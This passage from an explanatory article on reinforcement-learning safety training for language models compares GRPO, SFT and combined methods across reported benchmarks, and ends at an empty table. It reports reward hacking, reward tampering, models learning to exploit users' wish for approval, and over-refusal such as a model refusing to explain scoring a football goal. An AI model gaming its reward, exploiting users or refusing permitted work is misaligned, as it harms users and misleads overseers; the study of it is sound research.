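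The table shows how GRPO without reference answers affected four models. The first three result columns give harmful response rates, and the last gives over-refusal.

| Model, before → after GRPO | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.21% → 32.56% | 8.31% → 31.95% | 43.00% → 34.45% | 0.80% → 0.80% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.05% → 27.74% | 4.47% → 2.24% | 38.35% → 30.10% | 0.40% → 2.00% |
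| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 56.98% → 31.89% | 63.58% → 23.96% | 53.15% → 36.50% | 1.20% → 6.40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.33% → 18.77% | 53.99% → 7.70% | 49.70% → 12.40% | 0.40% → 25.60% |

The DeepSeek models started out less safe and improved much more. This is compatible with the formula, since a model that answers safely about half the time could produce many mixed groups. But it isn't strong support, because the same average could also come from a model that always refuses half the prompts and never refuses the rest.

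Qwen3-4B's result on StrongREJECT is harder to explain. The number of harmful answers rose from 26 to 100 out of 313, while the model became somewhat safer on the other two tests. A lack of mixed groups would explain why the model failed to improve, but not why it got so much worse.

Chen and colleagues also tried three RL methods that others had designed to counter vanishing advantages in other settings. On Qwen3-8B, the average error over the three harm tests and XSTest was between 16.1% and 16.5% with these methods, compared with 15.5% with ordinary GRPO. Recalculating the advantages apparently doesn't help much if the group has no safe answer to favour. Beacon supplies one as a reference answer.

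### Exploration among unsafe answers

When the advantages vanish, any other terms in the training objective still affect the policy. Besides the KL penalty, some versions of GRPO have an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability more widely. For a group with no advantages, the model then maximises

−λ₁ × KL(π ‖ π₀) + λ₂ × H(π),

where π₀ is the reference policy, H is entropy, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two terms. By the same reasoning as for a reward with a KL penalty, λ₁ log π₀(y) − (λ₁ + λ₂) log π(y) must be the same for every answer y at the maximum, and solving for π gives

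π*(y) = π₀(y)^α / Z, with α = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂).

Z again makes the probabilities sum to one. If both terms have a positive weight, α lies between 0 and 1, and raising probabilities to such a power brings them closer together. With equal weights, which Chen and colleagues used in their experiments, α is 0.5, so the formula takes square roots. Two unsafe answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.949 and 0.316, which Z rescales to 0.75 and 0.25. Their entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 0.81.

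The theorem assumes that every answer the policy can reach is unsafe and earns the same reward. The total probability of an unsafe answer is therefore 1 before and after the flattening, which only changes how that probability is divided among the answers. Chen and colleagues also say that the entropy bonus does not inherently favor unsafe answers.

Without the first of these assumptions, the bonus could help. Suppose the policy gives one unsafe answer with probability 0.99 and one safe answer with probability 0.01. Taking square roots and renormalizing raises the safe answer's probability to 0.09, and the chance that a group of eight contains both safe and unsafe answers rises from 8% to 53%. But if there were 99 different unsafe answers with probability 0.01 each, the safe one would stay at 0.01. Real models have very many possible answers, so the second case is probably closer to what happens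 on a prompt where the model almost always complies.

The result also depends on the entropy bonus. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) describes a safety run that used GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt but no entropy bonus or KL penalty. In that run, an all-unsafe group would leave the policy unchanged. With a KL penalty alone, α would be 1, and the update would move the policy back towards the reference policy. Leaving out the bonus avoids this kind of flattening, but the model would still learn nothing from an all-unsafe group.

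The theorem could explain why unsafe answers grew more diverse in Chen and colleagues' preliminary study. They measured diversity by *semantic entropy*, or variety in meaning rather than wording, which rose on difficult harmful prompts while the share of unsafe answers stayed high. But ordinary GRPO updates could also cause this. Suppose a policy gives a safe answer probability 0.2 and two unsafe answers probabilities 0.72 and 0.08. Under the push formula for RL, the common unsafe answer gets a push of −0.144 and the rare one −0.016, so the ratio between their probabilities falls from 9 to about 7.9 in one step. Training that discourages unsafe answers can therefore make the remaining ones more varied. A run without the entropy bonus would help separate the two causes, but Chen and colleagues' ablations remove other parts of the method.

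### Rewards that the wrong behaviour can satisfy

A mixed group is only useful if the scorer rewards the right answers. *Specification gaming*, also called *reward hacking*, occurs when a model earns a high reward through behaviour that its developers didn't want. For example, a model rewarded only for safety can learn to give blanket refusals. *Self-ReSET* (2026) addresses this with a scorer that labels both safety and refusal. A safe answer earns the reward only if it also meets a condition against refusing.

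Such a condition closes one loophole, but others depend on whose judgement the reward represents. In the example of the former partner's address, suppose the scorer predicts how satisfied the user will be. A user who wants the address might score the short refusal (R) 0.1, the refusal with reasons (E) 0.2, safe partial help (H) 0.6 and the unsafe answer (U) 0.9. The average reward under the original probabilities is 0.38.

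| Answer | Probability | Predicted satisfaction | Push on its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.112 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.036 |
| H | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.044 |
| U | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.104 |

RL is working as designed here when it makes the unsafe answer more likely. A few references such as H would be evidence that the developer wanted something other than satisfaction. The reward provides no such evidence, so it doesn't train the model to choose H over U.

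Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, studied a less obvious conflict between a reward and its purpose. They trained MedGemma, a medical language model with 4 billion parameters, to gather information about simulated patients and then choose an action. In one task, the model decides whether to renew a prescription. It can ask about 12 findings, such as declining kidney function, and then has five possible decisions. The reward is

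reward = value of the decision − 0.03 × number of questions,

where the value depends on the patient's hidden level of risk. This seems sensible, since a doctor shouldn't approve a dangerous prescription or ask pointless questions. The researchers first used SFT to teach the model a careful procedure, then continued with GRPO. They also tested a version of GRPO that gave extra credit during training for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's risk. The table gives average rewards on 60 test cases, without the extra credit.

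| Prescription renewal | All cases | High-risk cases | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | +0.386 | +0.151 | 2.2 |
| After SFT | +0.318 | +0.195 | 2.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +0.431 | +0.032 | 1.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO with credit for questions | +0.415 | +0.043 | 1.6 |

GRPO raised the overall reward by 0.113 but removed most of the reward on high-risk cases. Only seven of the 60 patients were high-risk, so a loss of 0.163 on each of them had little effect on the average. The other 53 cases gained about 0.15 each.

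Murphy and Saenz attribute the gain to shorter dialogues, but asking 1.5 fewer questions directly accounts for only 0.045 of it. The remaining 0.068 must come from decisions that scored better on average. The model seems to have learned to decide early in a way that suited most patients. This is still consistent with Murphy and Saenz's main point that the reward favoured a less careful procedure.

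Credit for questions delayed the decline but did not prevent it. At an early checkpoint, this version still scored +0.205 on high-risk cases, while ordinary GRPO had already fallen to −0.007. The typical dialogue became worse after RL, but another of the paper's measures, the best of 12 sampled dialogues, did not show this decline. For every high-risk patient, at least one of the 12 was about as good as the best possible strategy, both before and after RL.

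These results come from one training run per method and seven high-risk patients, so the exact figures are uncertain. The researchers repeated the main comparison three times in a diagnostic task. GRPO raised the average reward from +0.251 to +0.285 and cut the average number of questions from 2.5 to 1.8, while the best strategy used about 3.9. The average reward for high-risk patients fell from +0.160 to +0.098, but this group had only two patients.

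The 35 moderate-risk patients in the same task are more informative about the extra credit. On average, 38% of them had at least one nearly optimal dialogue out of 12 after ordinary GRPO, compared with 67% after GRPO with credit for questions. The credit needs careful tuning, though. On a task of choosing drug doses, the model asked only 1.2 questions when the credit was too small and 4.1 when it was too large, while the best strategy was to ask three.

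### Rare behaviour that RL doesn't restore

Murphy and Saenz also tested whether RL could repair a gap left by SFT. They trained diagnostic models on examples with few or no emergencies. The model that saw no high-risk examples never chose emergency treatment in the sampled dialogues, so RL had no successful attempt to reward. This is another case of the all-unsafe group, where the dangerous behaviour is missing an emergency.

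A second model, which kept 30% of the high-risk examples, chose emergency treatment in 21% of its sampled dialogues. For each of the 14 high-risk test patients, it produced at least one nearly optimal dialogue in 12 attempts, though its average reward on these patients was poor, at −0.285. RL using GRPO with credit for questions raised the average to +0.092, but afterwards the model produced a nearly optimal dialogue for only two of the 14 patients. A version that trained questioning and deciding separately had an average reward of +0.040 and produced a nearly optimal dialogue for five patients.

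With both methods, the model made the worst decisions less often but also stopped making most of the best ones. It learned something easier than the full emergency procedure, either asking too little or too much. So the mixed-group formula describes only a necessary condition, because even when the model samples a safe answer, an easier behaviour may earn enough reward to replace it.

Murphy and Saenz recommend two checks before RL. The first compares the best strategy with the best fixed decision to see whether gathering information is worth rewarding. The second samples several answers per case to see whether the desired behaviour ever appears. The diagnostic task passed both checks, but ordinary GRPO still lowered its high-risk average, so they present the checks as a way to rule out hopeless cases rather than as a guarantee.

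### Reward hacking in production training

In a simulator, a bad shortcut may affect only the task that rewards it. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking in production training environments in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Models that learned to hack rewards there also became misaligned more generally, according to the summary in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026). The misalignment appeared both in safety evaluations and in realistic tasks where the model acted as an agent.

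The remedies that worked included more diverse safety training and *inoculation prompting*, which instructs the model to show the unwanted behaviour during training so that it is less likely to show it at other times. Earlier work by Denison and colleagues found that standard safety training didn't stop models from progressing from easy reward hacks to tampering with the reward itself. Together, these findings suggest that the effect of safety training depends partly on the range of situations it covers. Eshuijs and colleagues caution that both studies used closed models and reported few training details, so other researchers can't easily check how far the results extend.

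### When existing safety survives

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that RL on mathematics and programming leaves safety intact, although the evidence so far might suggest that RL without references tends to make models less safe. In this kind of training, the scorer only checks whether the answer is correct or the code works. They tested six models on 1,418 harmful prompts before and after RL, and two models before and after SFT on mathematical reasoning.

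The average harmful response rate fell by 3.2 percentage points with RL and rose by 24.8 points with SFT. The average score on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4 barely changed with RL and rose by 0.83 with SFT. But the SFT models came from other research groups and used different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

RL results also differ between models in an important way that the average doesn't show. The table gives harmful response rates on the largest of the five test sets, 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails.

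| Starting model | Further training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, programming | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
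| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT, OpenThinker | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT, s1.1 | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The drop comes entirely from the mathematics model, which was very unsafe to begin with. The rate rose in the other four RL runs. Most of these increases are small enough to be noise, but the 32-billion-parameter model's rise of 5.8 points is about four standard errors. Its rates on the four smaller test sets changed by at most 2.5 points, some up and some down. The results therefore support the narrower claim that RL on mathematics can do much less damage to safety than some forms of SFT.

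Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect little damage. The best policy under a KL penalty weights each answer's original probability by w = exp(g/β), where g is here the probability that the answer succeeds. If s is the probability that it is safe, the change in average safety is

change = Cov(s, w) / mean of w,

with the covariance and the mean taken under the reference policy. If safe and unsafe answers succeed equally often, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. A reward for correct mathematics comes close to this on harmful prompts, where no answer can earn it.

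But the formula treats each prompt separately. Because prompts share the network's parameters, training on algebra can change answers to harmful requests even if the reward doesn't depend on them. Cho and colleagues also prove a limit on how much safety can change when success and safety are related, but it guarantees little at the settings they used. With β at 0.001, the best policy gives almost all its probability to successful answers. If the original model succeeded half the time, the limit on the change in safety is 1, which would allow a perfectly safe model to become completely unsafe.

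The argument doesn't apply when the reward depends on safety or on a user's approval, because success and safety are then related by design. Eshuijs and colleagues tested this situation by training 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with GRPO. Another model played the users and predicted how satisfied they would be with each answer. Half of the users wanted encouragement for something harmful or agreement with their politics, and the other half were open to advice. The researchers measured how much more harmful each model's answers to the first group became.

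When the model acted as a therapist, larger models became less harmful than smaller ones, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. The correlation was +0.81 when a general assistant advised users who were considering a harmful habit, and +0.72 for political questions. The researchers changed the advice setting step by step to find the cause. Calling the assistant a therapist removed the positive correlation, but the results came close to those for therapy only after the researchers also described the vulnerable users explicitly and removed differences in writing style. Larger models apparently responded better to an explicit warning, but were also better at noticing and exploiting a user's wish for approval.

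Earlier training also mattered. Eshuijs and colleagues ran the therapy experiment on two base models with 7 billion parameters, which hadn't had instruction or safety training. Both became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no harmful behaviour. The researchers conclude that safety training limits which harmful answers a model samples, and so which ones RL can reinforce. But the chat models had also had instruction training, so the comparison doesn't establish that safety training alone was responsible.

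The mixed-group formula also explains this result, except that harmful answers are now the rare ones. A model that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time will include one in about 5% of groups of five, the size used in this experiment. This rarity can keep a safe model from learning to exploit its users, just as a lack of refusals can keep an unsafe model from learning to refuse. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that off-policy training would lack this protection, since it can teach a model harmful text it would never have written. This is plausible, but they didn't test it because they trained only with GRPO.

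The protection is also temporary if harmful answers score higher. Each run used about 300 prompts from the users who wanted encouragement, so a 1% rate of harmful answers would still produce around 15 groups of five that contained one. If that answer scored 1 and the other four scored 0, its advantage would be +2. One of the therapy runs is consistent with this. The versions of Qwen1.5 with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with no measurable difference in how they treated the two kinds of user. The 4-billion-parameter model stayed that way for the first half of training, then changed sharply and ended up more harmful than the two smaller models in its family. Sampling its answers before RL would not have distinguished it from the two larger models, which did not change in this way.

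## Imitation first, exploration second

A short round of SFT before RL can make safe answers common enough to appear among the rollouts. It also teaches the model the format of a response, such as a reasoning trace followed by an answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example from mathematics, in which RL might raise a success rate from 10% to 80% but can't raise it from zero. Murphy and Saenz found the same limit with emergencies. SFT followed by RL is common enough that Chen and colleagues use it as a baseline for Beacon.

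### How much imitation to use

The first stage can be too strong as well as too weak. Suppose that when a model is asked for a former partner's address, it gives the unsafe answer (U) 97% of the time and gives the short refusal (R), the refusal with reasons (E) and safe partial help (H) 1% of the time each. A developer runs SFT with R as the reference answer, then switches to RL with groups of eight rollouts. The table shows the effect of applying the SFT pushes repeatedly, recalculating them after each step.

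| SFT steps | R | E and H, each | U | Groups with both safe and unsafe answers | Groups that include H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 97% | 22% | 8% |
| 3 | 59% | 3.9% | 34% | 96% | 27% |
| 20 | 96% | 0.7% | 2% | 16% | 6% |

Without SFT, 78% of the groups contain only unsafe answers. After three steps of SFT, almost every group has a mix of answers for RL to compare, and H has become more likely even though the reference was R. At first, nearly all the probability that SFT moves comes from U, by far the most common alternative to R, and some of it goes to E and H. After 20 steps, the model is mostly safe, but H is rarer than before training, so RL has few chances to find anything better than the short refusal.

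The table probably makes H look better than it would in real text, where a model that learns to open with a refusal would tend to lose H along with U.

### The TARS recipe

Kim and colleagues deliberately kept the first stage of their recipe, TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), light. They started with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that follows instructions but wasn't trained to write reasoning traces. DeepSeek-R1 wrote four responses to each of 1,000 harmful prompts, and the researchers removed those with empty traces, which left about 3,600 examples. They didn't require the responses to be perfectly safe, because the model only had to learn ways of reasoning that RL could later improve. They ran SFT for three epochs (passes through the data) with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, which sets the size of each update.

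The second stage used GRPO on 2,000 other prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.001. The researchers trained five models, varying the share of harmful prompts between 10% and 90%. Half of the harmless prompts were ordinary requests, and the other half came from the easier part of OR-Bench and only looked harmful.

On harmful prompts, a moderation model rated the answer from 0 to 1 for several categories of harm. The reward was 1 if the highest rating was below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus that rating. This threshold gave the model some freedom to explore. On harmless prompts, the reward came from a general preference model that rated how well the answer did what the user asked. Any response without the markers around its reasoning trace earned zero.

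Although the first stage used only harmful prompts, it made the model refuse less and become slightly safer. Training on stock refusals, by contrast, makes models refuse more harmless requests. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), three of five models trained on refusals alone rejected more than 80% of harmless prompts within ten steps, and the other two did so within 30. The content of the reference answers probably explains the difference, since DeepSeek-R1's responses discuss the request and sometimes offer safe help.

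### Light and heavy imitation before RL

Kim and colleagues tried three strengths of SFT and ran RL after each. Before RL, they also sampled eight answers to each harmless RL prompt. The table gives the average reward of all these answers and of the best answer in each set of eight.

| SFT before RL | Average answer | Best of eight | Trade-off after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁵, 3 epochs | 0.893 | 0.947 | Worst |
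| Learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁵, 3 epochs (TARS) | 0.912 | 0.950 | Best |
| Learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁴, 6 epochs | 0.849 | 0.912 | Between the two |

After heavy SFT, changing the share of harmful prompts in RL produced a narrower range of trade-offs between resisting attacks and answering harmless questions, and these were generally worse than those of TARS. The lightest SFT setting did worst because the model had not learned enough from the examples.

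Kim and colleagues conclude that light SFT leaves more varied answers for RL to explore, citing best-of-eight scores as evidence. But those scores also rise when the answers are better on average. The gap between the best and average scores is a more direct sign of variety, and it was largest after heavy SFT, at 0.064 compared with 0.038 for TARS. This doesn't prove that heavy SFT preserved more variety, because scores close to 1 leave less room for a gap. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that heavy training on harmful prompts made the model worse at harmless ones, so RL started with a weaker model.

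The heavy setting also changed both the learning rate and the number of epochs, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, changed only the number of epochs. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics for either 2 or 32 epochs, then applied the same RL recipe to both.

| Measure | 2 epochs | 32 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy per token before RL | 0.184 | 0.024 |
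| Average score before RL | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Average score after RL | 17.0% | 14.9% |

The model with 32 epochs of SFT was slightly better before RL but clearly worse after it. RL also changed its parameters less, even though its gradients were larger. Liu and colleagues largely undid the damage by averaging its parameters with those of the base model and resetting a small number of neurons. The resulting model scored only 5.4% before RL but 17.5% after it.

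A good score after SFT is therefore a poor guide to how well RL will work. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reach the same conclusion on reasoning tasks. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained agents to navigate screens, starting RL after one to five epochs of SFT. The agent given one epoch of SFT began RL with a lower reward but finished with the highest.

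This makes Kim and colleagues' explanation more plausible, but none of these four studies trained models for safety. The effect also varies in size. When Liu and colleagues repeated their test with Qwen3-8B as an agent, the average after RL was 53.8% with moderate SFT and 52.5% with excessive SFT. Heavy SFT also has a benefit in safety that it lacks in mathematics, because it can make unsafe answers rare. A developer who cares little about over-refusal might therefore accept the loss of variety.

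### Comparing TARS with its parts

To test whether RL was worth adding, Kim and colleagues instead gave the same lightly trained model either more SFT or DPO, using the same prompts and a matched amount of computation. For SFT, DeepSeek-R1 wrote eight responses per prompt, the same as the number of rollouts in RL. For DPO, they ranked eight responses by reward and made four pairs. They also trained a model with the same RL as TARS but without reasoning traces in either stage.

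They measured *defence success*, the share of attacked HarmBench prompts that the model doesn't answer harmfully, and compliance with XSTest's safe questions. Averaged over four attacks, TARS had the best trade-off between the two. RL without reasoning did better than SFT with reasoning, so exploration seems to have mattered more than the reasoning traces. Changing the share of harmful prompts in the training data barely affected the safety of the SFT and DPO models.

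The next table compares TARS with SFT under two of the attacks, PAIR and GCG. Both models trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. A response has an intact format if it contains the marker that ends the reasoning trace.

| Attack and measure | TARS | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR, responses with intact format | 99.89% | 94.79% |
| PAIR, defence success in those responses | 94.45% | 72.97% |
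| GCG, responses with intact format | 68.65% | 91.85% |
| GCG, defence success in those responses | 92.79% | 82.73% |

The figures for intact responses exclude almost a third of TARS's responses under GCG. When the format broke, defence success was 83.82% for TARS and 78.90% for SFT. Weighting both kinds of response by frequency gives about 90% for TARS and 82% for SFT under GCG, so TARS still has the higher rate.

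But under GCG, SFT with reasoning was safer than RL without it, the reverse of the result under PAIR. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model trained to reason can write harmful text in place of its reasoning and still finish with a safe answer. Their test scores only the text after the reasoning trace, so it counts such a response as safe.

The SFT baseline was also weak. Its learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ was ten times the rate in the light first stage and three times the rate in the heavy setting, which had already overfitted. On 500 mathematics problems, the SFT model scored 10% and the DPO model 8%, compared with 61% for the original model, 69% for TARS and 80% for RL without reasoning. The researchers also tried SFT with better-selected responses, more epochs or a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴. None of these versions achieved high defence success, and the learning rate mattered more than the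 examples or the amount of computation. They report no version at 3 × 10⁻⁵, the rate that worked best in the first stage, so their results show only that TARS beats SFT with too high a learning rate.

Kim and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the models' representations of prompts. They reduced these to two dimensions and measured the margin between attack prompts and XSTest's safe questions. The margin was 2.21 for TARS, 1.45 for DPO, 1.03 for SFT and 0.88 for RL without reasoning. RL without reasoning had the narrowest margin but a better trade-off than SFT, so a wide margin doesn't explain good behaviour.

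*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares TARS with a stronger baseline, SFT on STAR-1's filtered examples, on three distilled DeepSeek models. General ability in the table is the average score on two mathematics tests, two programming tests and a knowledge test.

| Model and training | Safe on StrongREJECT | Safe on WildJailbreak | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TARS | 99.4% | 87.6% | 46.0% |
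| 1.5B, SFT on STAR-1 | 95.9% | 85.6% | 43.5% |
| 7B, TARS | 91.1% | 78.0% | 63.5% |
| 7B, SFT on STAR-1 | 99.0% | 89.6% | 61.5% |
| 14B, TARS | 100% | 97.6% | 72.6% |
| 14B, SFT on STAR-1 | 99.7% | 92.8% | 68.7% |

TARS was safer than SFT on the smallest and largest models, but clearly less safe on the 7-billion-parameter one. It preserved general ability better at every size. These models already wrote reasoning traces before training, so the first stage had less to add than in the original experiment. TARS's mix of prompts should help most with over-refusal, but Sun and colleagues don't report over-refusal for TARS. In their separate test of over-refusal, the STAR-1 model refused 30% of XSTest's safe questions.

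### RL on harmful prompts alone

The first stage can also teach the model bad habits. When Kim and colleagues trained a model on harmful prompts alone, it learned to refuse harmless requests too. The reward reached 0.9993 out of 1, while the average response shrank to about 350 tokens. The model refused to explain how to shoot a goal in football, after reasoning that the user might want to injure another player. A model trained with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts answered the question at length.

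The researchers observed that the harmful-only model moved towards the shortest reasoning in its SFT examples. When those examples included some empty traces, RL produced a model that skipped its reasoning and only apologised. A small flaw in the reference data can therefore spread during RL if it offers an easy way to earn the reward.

Mixing in harmless prompts with their own reward avoided this collapse. Rating answers to harmful prompts with the general preference model instead gave a similar trade-off but a narrower range of outcomes. Adding prompts that only look harmful reduced refusals further without making the model less safe. The balanced model also varied the length of its reasoning by type of request, averaging 290 tokens for requests for hate speech and 457 for requests for expert advice.

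Sun and colleagues also needed harmless prompts in their RL data, even though their reward for harmful prompts favours constructive advice as well as safety. Without harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, their model refused 42% of XSTest's safe questions. Adding them reduced this to 10%, still above the original model's 3%, while average safety on two tests fell from 99.0% to 96.1%.

Sun and colleagues used 100 prompts in their first stage. On the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT raised the share of safe answers on StrongREJECT only from 52.1% to 56.9%, while the full method reached 99.0%. The first stage may need to add very little to a model that can already reason, but the choice of RL prompts then matters more. Sun and colleagues discarded prompts that the SFT model already handled well and favoured moderately difficult ones, which are more likely to produce groups of answers with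 different rewards. When they chose prompts at random, training did not converge.

### Separating the two stages with rule-based rewards

OpenAI tested what each stage contributes in an earlier system. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started from a written policy that assigned each request one of three responses: a brief refusal, a more sympathetic refusal for subjects such as self-harm, or a helpful answer. They broke the policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgemental language". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the reward combined these estimates:

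total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ.

Each φ is a number that describes the answer, usually one of these probabilities, and each w is a weight. To set the weights, the researchers generated answers of known quality for every prompt, including an ideal one and flawed ones. For an answer a that should rank above an answer b, the loss is

max(0, 1 + total reward of b − total reward of a),

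which reaches zero only when a leads by at least 1. The ideal answers also served as reference answers for SFT, so the same policy shaped both stages. RL used PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO.

The researchers compared this method with training on helpfulness data alone and with training that added safety ratings from human annotators. Members of the team then judged the answers without knowing which model produced them.

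| Training | Safe answers | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety data added | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards and SFT | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained on human ratings was the safest but refused far more harmless requests. Its first version had refused every harmless request in the evaluation set because the ratings contained too few low-ranked refusals. The researchers had to correct the data before using the model as a baseline.

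They then removed one part of the method at a time, using a smaller model. With SFT on the ideal answers but only the helpfulness reward in RL, the model was moderately safer than the helpfulness-only model but less safe than with the full method. With the rule-based reward but no safety SFT, the model was safe but over-refused more. Over-refusal also rose slightly when they dropped the helpfulness reward on safety-related prompts.

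Much of the safety therefore seems to have come from the reward, while SFT helped limit over-refusal. This is the reverse of what SFT on stock refusals does, probably because the ideal answers included helpful replies to borderline requests as well as refusals. But Mu and colleagues describe these variants as different points on the same trade-off between safety and over-refusal. On that reading, adding the SFT stage changed the balance between unsafe answers and over-refusals without reducing both.

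## Imitation and exploration in the same objective

A developer who runs SFT first and RL second has to pick one moment to stop imitating, and stopping too early or too late can spoil the RL that follows. Another option is to do both in every update. Training then maximises

average reward + λ × log π(y* | x),

where y* is the reference answer to the prompt x and λ is a weight. The first term is ordinary RL, and the second is the SFT loss with its sign reversed. When all the rollouts in a group are unsafe and earn the same reward, the first term has no effect, but the second still makes the reference answer more likely. How closely the model should follow that answer becomes a choice of λ.

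### Where a constant weight leads

In the example of the former partner's address, suppose every safe answer earns a reward of 1, the unsafe answer (U) earns 0, and the short refusal (R) is the reference. If training continues until the objective can't improve, the model gives only R for any positive λ. When R has a probability of 1, the average reward is 1 and the logarithm is 0, both at their maximum. A policy that sometimes gives the refusal with reasons (E) or safe partial help (H) earns no more reward and has a lower logarithm. A small λ only slows the move towards R.

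The pushes on the scores show when E and H start to suffer. If U has probability u, the average reward is 1 − u, so RL pushes up a safe answer of probability p by p × u. The reference term pushes E and H down by λ × p, as SFT does. Together these give

push on E or H = p × (u − λ).

E and H gain probability while U's probability is above λ, and lose it once U's falls below λ. U starts at 0.2, so with λ = 0.1, E and H gain until training has halved U's probability. With λ = 1, they lose from the first step. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would move this threshold but not remove it. The reference helps most while unsafe answers are common, and later it mainly takes probability from other safe answers.

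An entropy bonus changes the end point. Suppose the objective also includes h times the entropy, measured with natural logarithms, and h is small enough for U to be negligible. (With h = 0.1, U ends up with about 1/22,000 of E's probability.) Moving a little probability from E and H to R then leaves the reward unchanged, raises the reference term at the rate λ/x, where x is R's probability, and lowers the entropy term at the rate h × ln(2x/(1 − x)). These rates are equal at the optimum, so

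ln(2x / (1 − x)) = (λ/h) / x.

| λ/h | R | E and H, each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

The result depends on the ratio of the two weights, so the value of λ means little by itself. A KL penalty works similarly but preserves the original proportions. If a KL penalty of strength β replaces the entropy bonus, R's share is 0.5 when λ is 0 and about 0.78 when λ equals β.

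A reward that measures more than safety can also keep the policy producing H. If the reward is helpfulness × safety, with the earlier values of 0.1 for R, 0.3 for E, 0.7 for H and 0 for U, and there is no entropy bonus, the best policy gives R a probability of λ/0.6 and H the rest. At λ = 0.1, that is 0.17 for R and 0.83 for H. When λ is 0.6 or higher, the best policy produces only R.

If the reward covers only safety and nothing preserves variety, the developer has to limit the reference's influence some other way. They can stop training early, shrink λ over time, or use a gate that applies the reference term only to prompts where the model fails. If the gate opens only when all eight rollouts are unsafe, the average weight is λ × u⁸, where u is the probability that a rollout is unsafe. That weight is 0.78λ when u is 0.97 but only 0.004λ when u is 0.5. The reference would therefore have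 almost no effect long before the model became reliably safe, and the remaining improvement would come from RL.

### How Beacon combines the two

Beacon, a method from Chen and colleagues, is the most direct test of a combined objective for safety. For each prompt, the model samples eight answers. A reward model rates each answer, including its reasoning trace, for safety, helpfulness and honesty. An answer with a broken format receives zero reward.

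On harmful prompts, the reward is the safety rating alone. On benign prompts, it is the lower of the safety rating and the average of the safety, helpfulness and honesty ratings. If the model refuses a benign question and gets 1 for safety, 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for honesty, the refusal earns 0.6, so a safe and useful answer can earn more.

Beacon next filters the rollouts. It ranks them by advantage and pairs the highest with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. It then drops the quarter of pairs with the smallest gap in advantage. With eight rollouts, this removes one pair and leaves six answers to learn from. Chen and colleagues reason that answers close to the group's average carry little information and dilute the rest.

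On harmful prompts, Beacon adds the average per-token log-probability of a safe reference answer to the objective, with a weight of λ = 1. The reference comes from the *ThinkSafe* training data and consists of a reasoning trace, a final answer and the end-of-text token. On benign prompts, Beacon adds a KL penalty, also with a weight of 1. The underlying GRPO objective already applies a KL penalty and an entropy bonus to every prompt, so Beacon's penalty reinforces an existing constraint on benign prompts, and harmful prompts also have a KL penalty.

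Beacon has no gate, so it applies the reference term to every harmful prompt at every step, although Chen and colleagues justify the term mainly by pointing to groups in which every answer is unsafe. Its reward for harmful prompts also leaves out helpfulness. In the four-answer example, those two choices favour R, and only the entropy bonus and the KL penalty would keep the model producing E and H. The table of optimal shares doesn't predict Beacon's actual balance, though, because Beacon averages the reference term over tokens and rescales the rewards within each group.

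The next table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The first three columns are harmful response rates, the fourth is over-refusal, and the last is the average of all four.

| Training | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | XSTest | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
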